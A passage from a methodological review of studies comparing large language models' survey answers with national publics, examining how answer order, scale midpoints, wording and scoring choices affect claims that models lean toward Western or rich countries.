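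Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of a question's format with the differences between national publics. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411. They used 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection, each with a four-point scale and complete data for 15 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Jordan, Nigeria and Pakistan. Each model answered three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness.

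The researchers changed two features of the format. First, they reversed the scale, so that the answers to a question about the importance of religion ran from "very important" to "not at all important" in one version and in the opposite order in the other. The numbers 1 to 4 stayed in order down the page, so the test measures order and label effects together. Second, they asked the model to reply with either the number alone or the full text of its answer.

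Khan and colleagues placed the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with the four options at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. As a yardstick, they used the standard deviation between countries in the survey data, which is 0.114. Four countries with averages of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 would have almost exactly that standard deviation. In this example, countries with adjacent averages are 0.10 apart, and the highest and lowest are 0.30 apart. The yardstick is therefore closer to the distance between two fairly similar countries than to the distance between the most different ones.

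Both format changes significantly affected the answers of all five models. Khan and colleagues write that the shifts in these ten comparisons "frequently exceeded" 0.114, but they plot the individual results in a chart and give no count in the text. To reach 0.114, a model would have to move its answer by one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found a shift of about 0.20 for Phi-3-mini, nearly twice 0.114, though on a different set of questions.

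The size of the shifts in Khan and colleagues' test is slightly uncertain because their printed formula doesn't match their explanation, which describes the whole difference between the averages in the two formats. The formula multiplies each format's average by that format's share of the answers before subtracting, which gives half the difference when the shares are equal. If they used the formula as printed, the real shifts were twice as large as those in the chart.

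Comparing single answers with national averages also makes models look less stable. Two countries' averages can differ by a few hundredths, but changing a single model answer shifts it by at least 0.33, three times the benchmark. Averaging over 180 questions reduces this problem, since many answers don't change and some changes cancel out.

A large shift may not change which country a model most resembles. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.60. A model that moves from 0.48 to 0.60 switches from the first country to the second, but one that moves the same distance from 0.90 to 0.78 stays closest to the second. Khan and colleagues' comparison shows that the format can move a model's answers about as far as the distance between countries. Researchers would have to recalculate a country ranking in each format to find out whether the format changes it.

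#### Asking a model to answer for a country

Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. With a hand-written prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a given public than the models.

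This comparison is probably too strict if the researchers represented each country by its average answers. When people split evenly over four options, the typical person is 0.33 from the national average, so a real respondent would also be further from most countries than the countries are from one another. This effect could plausibly explain a ratio near 2, but it is unlikely to explain one above 6.

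In a less direct test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters, each rewritten to express opposite cultural values. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the choice between long-term and short-term values, but only 0.015 when the letters differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

#### When "no preference" is an option

Khan and colleagues' last experiment concerned a claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The original researchers had made the model choose between two outcomes without letting it call them equal. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another. They covered every pair among 11 countries, in both orders.

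On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model's answers produced a ranking of countries, much as in the earlier study. When the scale had five points, with "no preference" in the middle, the model chose that option in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

A model that chooses "no preference" every time could be treating the lives as equal. But developers also train chat models to avoid offensive statements, and this training might lead a model to pick the neutral option regardless of what it would favour if forced to choose. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It does show that a ranking of countries can depend entirely on whether the scale has a midpoint, which matters for survey items, only some of which have one.

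### Ten changes to World Values Survey questions

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested a wider range of changes. They built on Tjuatja and colleagues' design but used 62 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey instead of questions from American polls.

All nine models were instruction-tuned. The largest were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The others, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B. The prompt told each model to pick an option and reply only with its label.

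For some of the ten changes, the researchers reversed the answer options, removed "don't know", or added or removed a midpoint. For others, they rewrote the question with typing errors, synonyms or a full paraphrase. They also added a sentence stressing how important the answer was to their research, and they combined a paraphrase with reversed options. The midpoint change needed two versions, so with the original there were 12 versions of each question. Each model answered every version 25 times, for a total of 9 × 62 × 12 × 25 = 167,400 simulated interviews.

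#### A preference for the last option

All nine models tended to favour the last option, although Rupprecht and colleagues had expected them to favour the first. When the researchers reversed a scale, the models chose the original first answer much more often now that it was last. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often.

That ratio may make the effect seem larger than it is. An increase from 1% to 20% of answers and one from 4% to 80% are both twentyfold, but the second would change a model's similarity to a country far more. A difference in percentage points would be easier to compare with Khan and colleagues' yardstick.

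#### Model size and paraphrase

The researchers measured stability by counting how often a model gave exactly the same distribution of answers to the changed question as to the original. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often did so on more than half of the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B did so on fewer than 5% on average.

Exact agreement is a hard test for a model that varies its answers. A model that splits 50/50 between two options would produce the same count in two sets of 25 answers to the same question only about 11% of the time, while one that never varies would always pass. The smaller models varied their answers more, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the changes could be randomness.

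Paraphrasing a question changed most models' answers more than replacing five of its words with synonyms did. Combining a paraphrase with reversed options had the largest effect on every model except Phi 3.5 Mini. Reversing the options also had a larger effect than removing "don't know" or stressing the importance of the research. Longer scales made most models' answers less stable, which is relevant to the World Values Survey because many of its items use ten-point scales.

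The larger models' answers moved towards the centre when the scale had a midpoint. On the longest scales, with eleven options, every model except Llama 3.2 1B chose the middle more often than any other option. This tendency would bring a model closer to publics whose answers also cluster around the middle, whatever the question.

Some models also failed to answer questions on particular topics. Qwen 2.5 7B gave no valid answer on the scale in 91.3% of interviews about elections, even when the question was in its original form. A similarity score based only on valid answers would leave out nearly all of its interviews on that subject.

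### First option or last option

The preference for the last option seems to contradict A-bias, since "A" was also the first option in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' main experiment. Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast, but neither study tested this directly.

The labels are one possible explanation. Earlier models were influenced more by an option's letter than by its position, but Rupprecht and colleagues labelled the options with numbers. Without a preference for "A" masking it, an underlying preference for the last option could have become visible.

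Rupprecht and colleagues describe the reversal in two conflicting ways. In their main description the numbers stay in place, but in an appendix example each number moves with its answer. The table shows the difference for a four-point scale.

| Original | Reversed, numbers stay | Reversed, numbers move |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Very important | 1: Not at all important | 4: Not at all important |
| 2: Rather important | 2: Not very important | 3: Not very important |
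| 3: Not very important | 3: Rather important | 2: Rather important |
| 4: Not at all important | 4: Very important | 1: Very important |

The models favoured whichever answer came last if the numbers moved with the answers, but they might instead have favoured the highest number if the numbers stayed in place. The appendix example comes from the version that also has a paraphrase, so the researchers may have treated the two versions differently.

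Written replies are a less likely explanation. The models had to reply with only a label, so the written answer was usually little more than the first token, as in the earlier study.

Training may matter too. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 1,235 opinion questions, with five rewordings of each scale and six orders. Base models tended to choose early options and sometimes reversed their opinion on the same question. Instruction tuning reduced the variation in answers by about half. This fits the idea that base models favour the start of a list more strongly than chat models do, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found about as much bias towards option A in tuned models as in base models.

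The same model can favour the first option in one question format and the last in another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models change their answers under social pressure, includes an order test on six models. Order effects were mostly small except in GPT-5 mini. When that model restated its view in its own words, the order moved its answers 15.8 percentage points towards the option listed first. The order moved its answers towards the option listed last by 23.3 points in yes/no questions and 12.9 points in forced choices. A model's preference for one end of the list in one format is therefore weak evidence of its preference in another.

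Rupprecht and colleagues compare their result with people's tendency to choose the last options they hear in spoken surveys. The resemblance does not show a shared cause, since the models receive text. Researchers comparing models with countries therefore cannot correct every model by subtracting one standard preference for "A" or for the last option listed.

### The importance of God

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) illustrate the problem using a World Values Survey question about how important God is in the respondent's life. They asked GPT-4o to answer as a married, highly educated man of 52 from Berlin. With 10 as "very important" and 1 as "not at all important", the model answered 6. When they swapped the meanings of 10 and 1, it answered 8.

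An 8 on the reversed scale corresponds to a 3 on the original, so the imagined German went from moderately religious to not very religious. A consistent answer would have been 5. On Khan and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale, the change from 6 to 3 is 0.33, about three times their yardstick. The question had no list of options, so the position of an answer could not have caused the change. A tendency to choose higher numbers could have caused it, but a single example is not enough to establish that tendency.

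The full experiment used ten questions from the World Values Survey and covered Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in text before answering. For each country, the models had to imitate the same kind of man, with Dhaka or New York in place of Berlin.

The table shows how well each model matched the country's survey answers when prompted in English, first with the original scale and then with the reversed one. An exact match on every question scores 100. On numerical scales, a close answer gets partial credit.

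| Model | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 → 75 | 85 → 62 | 60 → 63 |
| GPT-4 | 69 → 75 | 66 → 67 | 74 → 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 → 64 | 78 → 76 | 47 → 46 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 56 → 66 | 57 → 76 | 47 → 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 → 75 | 78 → 84 | 66 → 68 |

The scores changed by about 8 points on average, and for three of the five models the best-matched country changed too. GPT-4 went from matching the United States best to matching it worst. With only ten questions, one very different answer can lower a score by up to 10 points. The researchers also used a temperature of 0.7, so some scores might have changed by chance even without any reversal.

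These scores measure how well a model imitates a given country, so they are weak evidence of which country it resembles by default. They do show that changing the scale can change the ranking of countries in a comparison based on ten questions. DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest that changing the scale can affect a model even when it reasons before answering.

#### Answers without a scale

Kabir and colleagues then replaced the scales with propositions such as "Abortion is always justifiable". They told the models either to take a clear stance or to express themselves freely, and GPT-4o converted the replies to points on the original scale. On the question about God, GPT-4o now wrote that it would not see spirituality as a universal necessity, or that the importance of God was subjective.

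In English, the best score came from one of these two methods in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. Kabir and colleagues take this as evidence that models match cultures better when researchers do not force a choice. (The Bengali results look unreliable. In the published table, the scores under the last three methods repeat the English scores under the first three, for all five models.)

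The higher scores have other possible causes. The wording changed along with the format, since a one-sided proposition is a different question from a scale that names both ends. Replies that call a matter subjective may also end up near the middle of the scale, where this scoring method rules out very low scores. On a ten-point scale, an answer of 5 or 6 always gets at least 44% of the maximum score, while an answer at one end can get zero.

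GPT-4o's coding seems fairly sound. The researchers agreed with it on 95.7% of the 200 replies they checked by hand. For Germany and the United States, 5% to 7% of the freely written replies contained no opinion that GPT-4o could classify.

Other studies disagree about how well models' free-text answers match their survey answers. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, which found a median rank correlation of only 0.04 (1 would be perfect agreement) between models' values on a questionnaire and in free text. They also cite Moore and colleagues, who found models fairly consistent across the two formats.

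### Tests of newer models

None of the tests by Khan, Rupprecht, Kabir and their colleagues includes a model from 2026, and newer studies cover order effects mostly outside national surveys. Order effects in more recent systems can be large or small. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, they were large in GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and small in the other five models.

Overall results can hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines how often a model answers "unknown" to questions that invite social stereotypes. The overall rate differed by only 0.21 percentage points between one fixed arrangement of the options and an average over three. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the options moved. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI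 changes the opinions in people's messages, found that reversing the order of the answers moved its summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584, though position affected the underlying results.

At least one study has tested the effect of wording on a 2026 model. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. They placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their answers to such questions. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values.

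Nguyen and Ahmad wrote the instructions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units on the map, a distance they describe as comparable to those between countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by at most 0.11. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its most common answer in 25 of 29 wordings. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale, equivalent to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than Khan and colleagues' yardstick.

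The researchers also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. They added the variation between repeated answers to the variation between wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions. In those cases, the model's own answers varied more than the models differed from one another.

A high ratio does not rule out a Western lean. The denominator is the spread between models, not between countries, so it shrinks when the models give similar answers. If every model gave nearly the same strongly Western answer, small changes in wording could push the ratio above 1 even though the models' answers remained far from those of most non-Western publics.

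## 2024 to 2026: whether a Western lean survives in later country comparisons

Changing the format can move a model's answers about as far as two similar countries differ, so a lean found in one format needs support from other formats. Since 2024, researchers have compared models with national publics using option probabilities, written numbers, stated percentages and free-text advice. They mostly still find a lean towards rich or Western publics, but the countries involved vary, and so do the ways a model without opinions could produce the same result.

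### The average human

Tao and colleagues (2024), in *PNAS Nexus*, put ten World Values Survey questions to five GPT models. According to a summary in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), the instructions were in English and told each model it was an average human being. All five models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

When the instructions named the person's home country, the models released after GPT-3.5 Turbo adapted better than the older ones, although naming the country sometimes made the match worse. Refusals were too rare to explain the lean. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, in 30 of 1,070 cases on abortion and 2 of 1,070 on homosexuality.

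The agreement between the five models is weak evidence because one company made them all and there were only ten questions. The summary does not mention a change in option order or a comparison with the uniform respondent.

A model that followed the instructions perfectly would answer as an average person worldwide would, not give its own view. The lean that Tao and colleagues found is therefore in how the models portray a typical human.

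### From Nigeria towards the United States

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang compared models before and after tuning. They tested nine models, all with about 7 billion parameters: the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, four chat models built on them, and three intermediate versions. They used the 245 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection that had answers from the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia.

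They read the probability each model gave each option and scored the model's similarity to each country. The table shows the model's similarity to the United States minus its similarity to another country, in percentage points.

| Compared with | Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | −2.5 | +3.5 |
| Jordan | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| China | +1.4 | +3.1 |

Both base models were closer to Nigeria than to the United States, but after tuning, every model was closer to the United States. The gap between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly.

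#### The base models' resemblance to Nigeria

Evenly spread answers could explain why the base models were closer to Nigeria, if Nigerians were more divided than Americans on these 245 questions. The difference between the two publics would not have to be large. On a two-option question, the uniform respondent's similarity score is 2.7 points higher with a public split 67/33 than with one split 70/30. That score uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, but Ryan, Held and Yang say they used the divergence, which is the square of the distance. If they did, a gap of 2.5 points would need a larger difference between the publics, such as 59/41 against 70/30.

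This explanation assumes that the base models' answers were close to uniform, but the researchers did not report how evenly the answers were spread. They also did not vary the option order in their main analysis, and other small base models often put nearly all their probability on "A". A model like that would most resemble the public that most often chose the first option. Neither explanation requires the model to have learned anything about Nigerian opinion.

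#### Why evenness explains the shift less well

Tuned models usually give more concentrated answers, so tuning could have brought the gap with Nigeria from −2.5 to about zero without making the model's answers reflect American opinion.

It could even have pushed the gap above zero. A model that puts most of its probability on one option, and often picks the majority's answer, scores higher with a more united public. Suppose a tuned model puts all its probability on one option and picks the majority's answer three-quarters of the time in both countries. If the public splits 70/30 in the United States and 67/33 in Nigeria, the model scores 1.2 points higher with the United States. If we use the divergence and a 59/41 split for Nigeria, the advantage is 2.9 points, most of the observed 3.5.

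The results for Jordan and China are harder to explain this way. If the base model was near-uniform, its slightly higher scores with the United States imply that Americans were a little more divided than Jordanians and Chinese. More concentrated answers should then have reduced or reversed the American advantage. Instead, it grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points over Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 over China. Agreement with Americans' actual answers better explains these increases.

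A change in letter preference is still possible. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed Falcon's favoured letter from "C" to "D", and such a change would bring a model's answers closer to those of publics that often choose later options. But Ryan, Held and Yang found similar trends in four chat models with different training data. It would be a coincidence if all four had changed their letter preferences in ways that brought them closer to the United States, though the four were built from two base models.

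#### Where the shift could have come from

Of the four chat models, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. The other three learned from preferences that GPT-4 supplied, so the shift doesn't require direct feedback from American judges. GPT-4 may have passed on preferences from its own training.

The researchers also examined the *reward model* used to train Starling, one of the chat models. A reward model scores possible replies, and training pushes the language model towards high-scoring ones. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the reward model to score replies naming each of 181 countries.

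The ranking of countries by Starling's reward model closely matched how favourably Americans had rated them in Gallup polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. But Starling itself ranked the countries differently, much like the other models built on Mistral. Ryan, Held and Yang conclude that a reward model has little influence on a chat model's answers about subjects that don't come up in training. A reward model that favours American views is therefore not enough to explain why a chat model's survey answers move towards American opinion.

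### The global-average respondent

Liu and colleagues had eight instruction-tuned models write a percentage for every option on 144 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, rather than using option probabilities. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and two DeepSeek models. The researchers compared the percentages with the answers of 66 countries and territories, using the same score as Santurkar and colleagues, which accounts for how far apart the options are on a scale.

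The instruction was to predict how humans might respond, so this study, too, tested the models' predictions about people in general. Each prompt included five examples with random percentages to show the format, and an instruction not to copy them.

GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. Across the models, the highest-ranked countries typically included the United States, Canada, Chile, Thailand, Mongolia and Slovakia. Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt were near the bottom. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.786 with Egypt. When the prompt was in English, all eight models, including the three from Chinese companies, scored higher with Germany than with China.

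#### Mongolia and Slovakia

A simple Western lean does not explain why Mongolia ranks near the top. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned about Mongolia and Slovakia indirectly, through regional media or texts in related languages, but their comparison of the countries with one another points to a simpler explanation.

The six countries closest to DeepSeek-R1 were also close to one another, and the six furthest from it were far from that group. Among the furthest six, Jordan, Libya and Egypt resembled one another, but Bangladesh, China and Myanmar had low similarity scores with most other countries. Those three could therefore rank last for a model simply because their publics give unusual answers.

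To allow for this, the researchers introduced a second imaginary respondent, the *global-average respondent*, whose answer distribution is the average of the national distributions. Unlike the uniform respondent, it has opinions, but it does not favour any one country's. The useful figure is then the model's score with a country minus the global-average respondent's score with that country.

The following table uses invented figures for the trust question. In the five countries, the share who say that most people can be trusted averages 55%. A model gives that answer a 60% share. With two options, the score is one minus the difference between the shares.

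| Country | Share who trust | Model's score | Global average's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

Country 2 ranks second because its answers are typical, and the global-average respondent resembles it even more than the model does. Countries 4 and 5 disagree strongly with each other, but both rank last because they are far from the average. Even so, the model is closer to country 5 than the global-average respondent is.

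Mongolia, Slovakia and Chile are like country 2. DeepSeek-R1 scored well with all three, but the global-average respondent scored better. The model also scored below the average respondent with the countries at the bottom, so those countries' unusual answers don't fully explain the low scores.

#### The lean that remains

Against this baseline, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as the average respondent was, and closer than the average respondent to some other developed countries. It was further from most countries, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. The researchers also used the North American average as a baseline. The model was closer than that average to Canada, about as close to the United States, and further from Mexico, Guatemala and Puerto Rico.

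A model can be expected to match most countries less closely than the average respondent does, because the average is built from the countries' own answers and random errors move a model away from it. The evidence for a lean is that the model does as well as the average respondent for the United States and better for a few other rich countries.

This evidence does not extend to Aya 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, which did not beat the average respondent for any country. These models could still have a relative Western lean if they fell short by less for Western countries.

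The average also depends on which countries took part. According to Liu and colleagues, Wave 7 covered 12 Spanish-speaking countries. This may have pulled the average towards Latin America and helped make Chile look typical.

#### Order and evenness in the percentages

As a check, the researchers shuffled the options and compared the new country scores with the originals. Correlations ranged from 0.966 for Aya 23 to 0.997 for GPT-5. Option order therefore had little effect on which countries these models resembled, at least when the models wrote percentages. Changing the number of examples, or the percentages in them, also made little difference.

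Shuffling the answer options does not rule out evenly spread answers as a cause of any Western lean, and the study has no baseline respondent that chooses every option equally often. The global-average respondent is only a partial substitute. Averaging 66 countries smooths out their differences, so its answers may be nearly uniform on divisive questions, but not on questions that most people everywhere answer alike.

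If the models wrote cautious percentages centred on the middle of each scale, countries where most people chose middle answers would also rank high, whatever their region. Scoring the uniform respondent against each of the 66 countries would show how much of the ranking this explains.

### A measure that does not reward even answers

*LLMs and Cultural Values* uses a correlation, so countries with divided publics have no automatic advantage. The researchers put 39 items from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen. The models answered each item with a number on its scale, in 11 languages and 12 times per prompt.

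To compare the models with countries, the researchers kept 23 World Values Survey items and converted every average answer to a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated the Pearson correlation between a model's 23 averages and each country's. A correlation of 1 means the model's answers rise and fall from question to question in the same pattern as the country's, and 0 means no linear relationship.

The uniform respondent averages 0.5 on every question. Because this average does not vary between questions, it has no correlation with any country. A model therefore cannot get a high score just by spreading its answers evenly.

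The table shows correlations averaged over the ten models. In the first column, the prompt told the model to answer as "a human", and the correlations are also averaged over all 11 prompt languages. The second column uses the same instruction, but only in the language paired with the country. In the third, the prompt also asked the model to answer as a person from that country.

| National public | As a human, all languages | As a human, country's language | As a person from the country |
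|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| United States | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Netherlands | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Japan | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Russia | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| China | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Iran | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Turkey | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Egypt | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| India | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The divide is wide and does not depend on prompting in English. When prompted in Arabic to answer as a human, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.69 with German opinion and 0.26 with Egyptian opinion. Even when an English prompt told them to answer as an Indian, the correlation was 0.67 with German opinion and 0.20 with Indian opinion.

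Japan ranks near the top, so "Western" is not quite the right word for this lean. The four leading publics are all rich democracies whose opinions are strongly correlated, so a model that resembles one will probably resemble them all.

Unusual national opinions could explain China's low correlation with the models, because Chinese answers did not correlate strongly with those of any other country in the study. That explanation fits Egypt, Iran and Turkey poorly, because their answers form a cluster. The models' answers followed the other cluster much more closely. The study does not report correlations for the global-average respondent, but an average of these 11 countries would be unlikely to favour one cluster so heavily.

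#### Which questions produce the lean

Ten of the 23 items concern ethical norms, mostly whether acts such as abortion, casual sex or suicide are justifiable. The researchers chose them because countries differ most on them. A model that resembles tolerant publics on these ten items can correlate highly with those publics even if its other answers are very different from theirs.

The models were fairly neutral on most topics but progressive on some, especially social tolerance. Average acceptance of homosexuality varied greatly across the ten publics that were asked about it (the survey omitted the question in Egypt), while the models expressed high acceptance in nearly every language. The relative spread between countries was 0.59 for people and 0.10 for models that answered as a human.

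A correlation also doesn't measure how strong an opinion is. A model whose answers stay between 0.45 and 0.55 can correlate perfectly with a country whose answers run from 0.1 to 0.9 if both sets of answers follow the same pattern.

The scale could have contributed to the tolerant answers. The highest number on these items means full acceptance, and Rupprecht and colleagues found that nine models favoured the last option. A tendency to choose high numbers would make a model look tolerant on all ten items, but none of the study's prompt variants reversed the scale. Testing a reversed scale would matter more here than further changes of language.

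#### Answering as a human or as an AI

The researchers also prompted the models without assigning a perspective, as Durmus and colleagues had done in their first condition. The models then switched between answering as people and as AI systems. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes wrote that it was not important at all because an AI does not need leisure. GPT-4 gave a usable number for only 55% of these prompts.

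The researchers left this condition out of their comparison with countries. A country score based on such answers mixes opinions about human life with a model's statements about itself, and the mix can change between questions.

### Advice instead of survey answers

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer in free text, so they had no lettered options to choose from. Each model received ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage, caring for ageing parents and questioning a doctor. Every prompt ended with "What should I do?"

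The users supposedly came from ten countries. For nine of them, the prompts appeared in the local language with and without the country named, and in English with the country named. The American version was in English with no country named. The prompts produced 840 replies.

Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 for strongly collectivist to 5 for strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with a benchmark derived from World Values Survey answers in the user's country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

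Because the models wrote free text, option order and answer letters cannot have caused these gaps. The comparison with the survey introduces other problems.

#### Two scales that may not match

A rating of advice and a rescaled survey answer measure different things, so a 3 on one need not equal a 3 on the other. This difference matters for the American results. The table is calculated from the study's published benchmarks and ratings, with the gaps taken before rounding.

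| User's country | Survey benchmark | Rating of the advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 2.8 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| China | 2.5 | 3.7 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 3.2 | 4.1 | +0.9 |
| India | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.2 | +0.7 |
| United States | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.3 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |

The paper names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but by its own figures Russia and China have larger gaps than India. More importantly, the advice was also too individualist for Americans, by about 0.65 points. If that difference comes from the mismatch between the scales, it should be subtracted from every country's gap, which lowers the average for the other nine countries from 0.77 to about 0.12.

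The models may really give Americans more individualist advice than most Americans would endorse. But the study cannot distinguish this from a mismatch of scales, and the American figure is based on only 30 replies. The gap for Nigeria remains large either way.

The default advice does not closely match American values on this measure either. Its rating of 4.2 is closer to the Japanese benchmark than to the American one. If the benchmarks are right, advice can be individualist without being Western.

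#### Doubts about the benchmarks

Some benchmarks are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, probably because the calculation rescaled the countries' scores so that the lowest became 1 and the highest became 5. If so, the size of each gap depends partly on which other countries were in the comparison. The paper instead attributes these values to national averages at the end of the survey scale, but that would require every respondent in a country to give the same extreme answer.

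These extremes also determine the direction of some results. Japan's benchmark is 5.00, the maximum score, on four of the ten dilemmas, so on those four the models could only match Japan or appear more collectivist. Jeripity Venkata takes Japan's negative gap as a sign that the models' advice reflects an outdated stereotype of Japanese society. The gap remained after three dilemmas about marriage and gender were removed, but two of the remaining dilemmas still had a benchmark of 5.00.

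The paper's item numbers also don't match those in *LLMs and Cultural Values* for the same survey wave. The paper gives obedience as question 31 and attitudes to divorce as question 45. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the items on what children should learn are 7 to 17, and those on whether acts such as abortion are justifiable fall between 178 and 193. This may be a labelling mistake, but if the numbers show which answers were used, some of the paper's benchmarks measure something other than the stated topic. The paper also gives India's benchmark for women's careers as 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in the table.

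#### Doubts about the dilemmas and the ratings

Many of the people in the dilemmas already want the individualist outcome. One says she does not want to give up her career, and another hates the degree course their parents chose. A model that sides with the user will look individualist, even if it would side just as readily with a user who wanted to put family first. Rewriting each dilemma with the opposite wish would test this.

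When a user disagreed with a manager in a workplace where open objections were risky, the models tended to recommend caution, and this advice was 0.26 points less individualist than the benchmark.

The rating models were also given the user's country, so they might have rated the same advice differently for an Indian and a German. Any lean the models shared would also affect both ratings. Human raters who did not know the country would remove the first problem and reduce the second. The models' scores correlated at only 0.575.

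### Where the formats agree

In the studies that score countries directly, models were less similar to China than to Germany or the United States. Llama 2 Chat's option probabilities were closer to the United States than to China. The eight models that wrote percentages were closer to Germany than to China, and the ten models that wrote numbers had much higher correlations with Germany and the United States than with China. Egypt was also near the bottom in both studies that included it. Option letters, option order and evenly spread answers affect these formats differently, so no single artifact easily explains all the results.

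Both the written numbers and the advice also suggest that the lean is strongest on sex, marriage and gender, although the advice study's benchmarks weaken its evidence. In the written numbers, the lean was clearest on questions about social tolerance. In the advice, the largest gaps were on women's careers after marriage, at 1.85 points, and arranged marriage, at about 1.8.

An older free-text study gives some support for a Western lean. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Benkler and colleagues (2023) gave text-davinci-003 six World Values Survey questions without an answer scale and had another model score the replies. They found that the replies leaned towards the moral views of WEIRD and younger people.

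These results are not fully independent. Most of them use the World Values Survey for the human answers, so any distortion in its national figures will recur across those results. Several of the studies also tested the same models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three of the studies asked about an average human or humans in general, so their agreement is evidence more of who the models describe as typical than of the views their advice favours.

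### Where they disagree

Countries between the two extremes rank differently from study to study. Chile was near the top when models wrote percentages, while Brazil had a correlation of only 0.35 when they wrote numbers. Japan was in the leading group when models wrote numbers, but was not among the countries that consistently ranked highest when they wrote percentages. A claim that models resemble "the West" can therefore mean that they resemble English-speaking countries, rich democracies or countries with typical opinions, depending on the study.

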